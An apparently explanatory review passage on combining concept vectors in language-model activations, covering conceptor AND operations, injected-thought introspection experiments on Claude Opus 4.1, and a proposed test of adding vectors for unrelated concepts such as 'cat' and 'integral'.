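*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) represents each concept by a group of directions instead of one. Its AND operation keeps only the directions that both concepts share, so little remains when the concepts are unrelated. The paper combines political stance with sentiment, which overlap very little in activation space. Because the overlap is so small, removing one concept while keeping the other works well. For *cat* and *integral*, AND would presumably leave almost nothing, whereas a sum would keep both.

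Other experiments add one concept to a text or image about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added a concept's vector to the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. It sometimes named the concept, and did so before the vector had affected any of its written text.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) comes closer to testing two unrelated concepts together. A model received an image of one thing and the vector of another, and had to report what it saw and what it thought. It reported both in 9% to 13% of its answers when the vector was added at layer 33, but in only about 1% at layer 37. So the two concepts can sometimes remain distinct, although one of them came from an ordinary image rather than an added vector.

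None of these experiments adds the vectors of two unrelated things and asks the model to describe the result. The earlier work on mixtures of wealth and gender measured how far later activations moved, not what the model wrote. A direct test could add the vectors for *cat* and *integral* to a neutral prompt and count how often the answers mention both. It would need comparisons with each vector alone and with random vectors of the same length. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, strong vectors added at the image positions led the model to report an injected thought in about half the trials, but random directions did so just as often.
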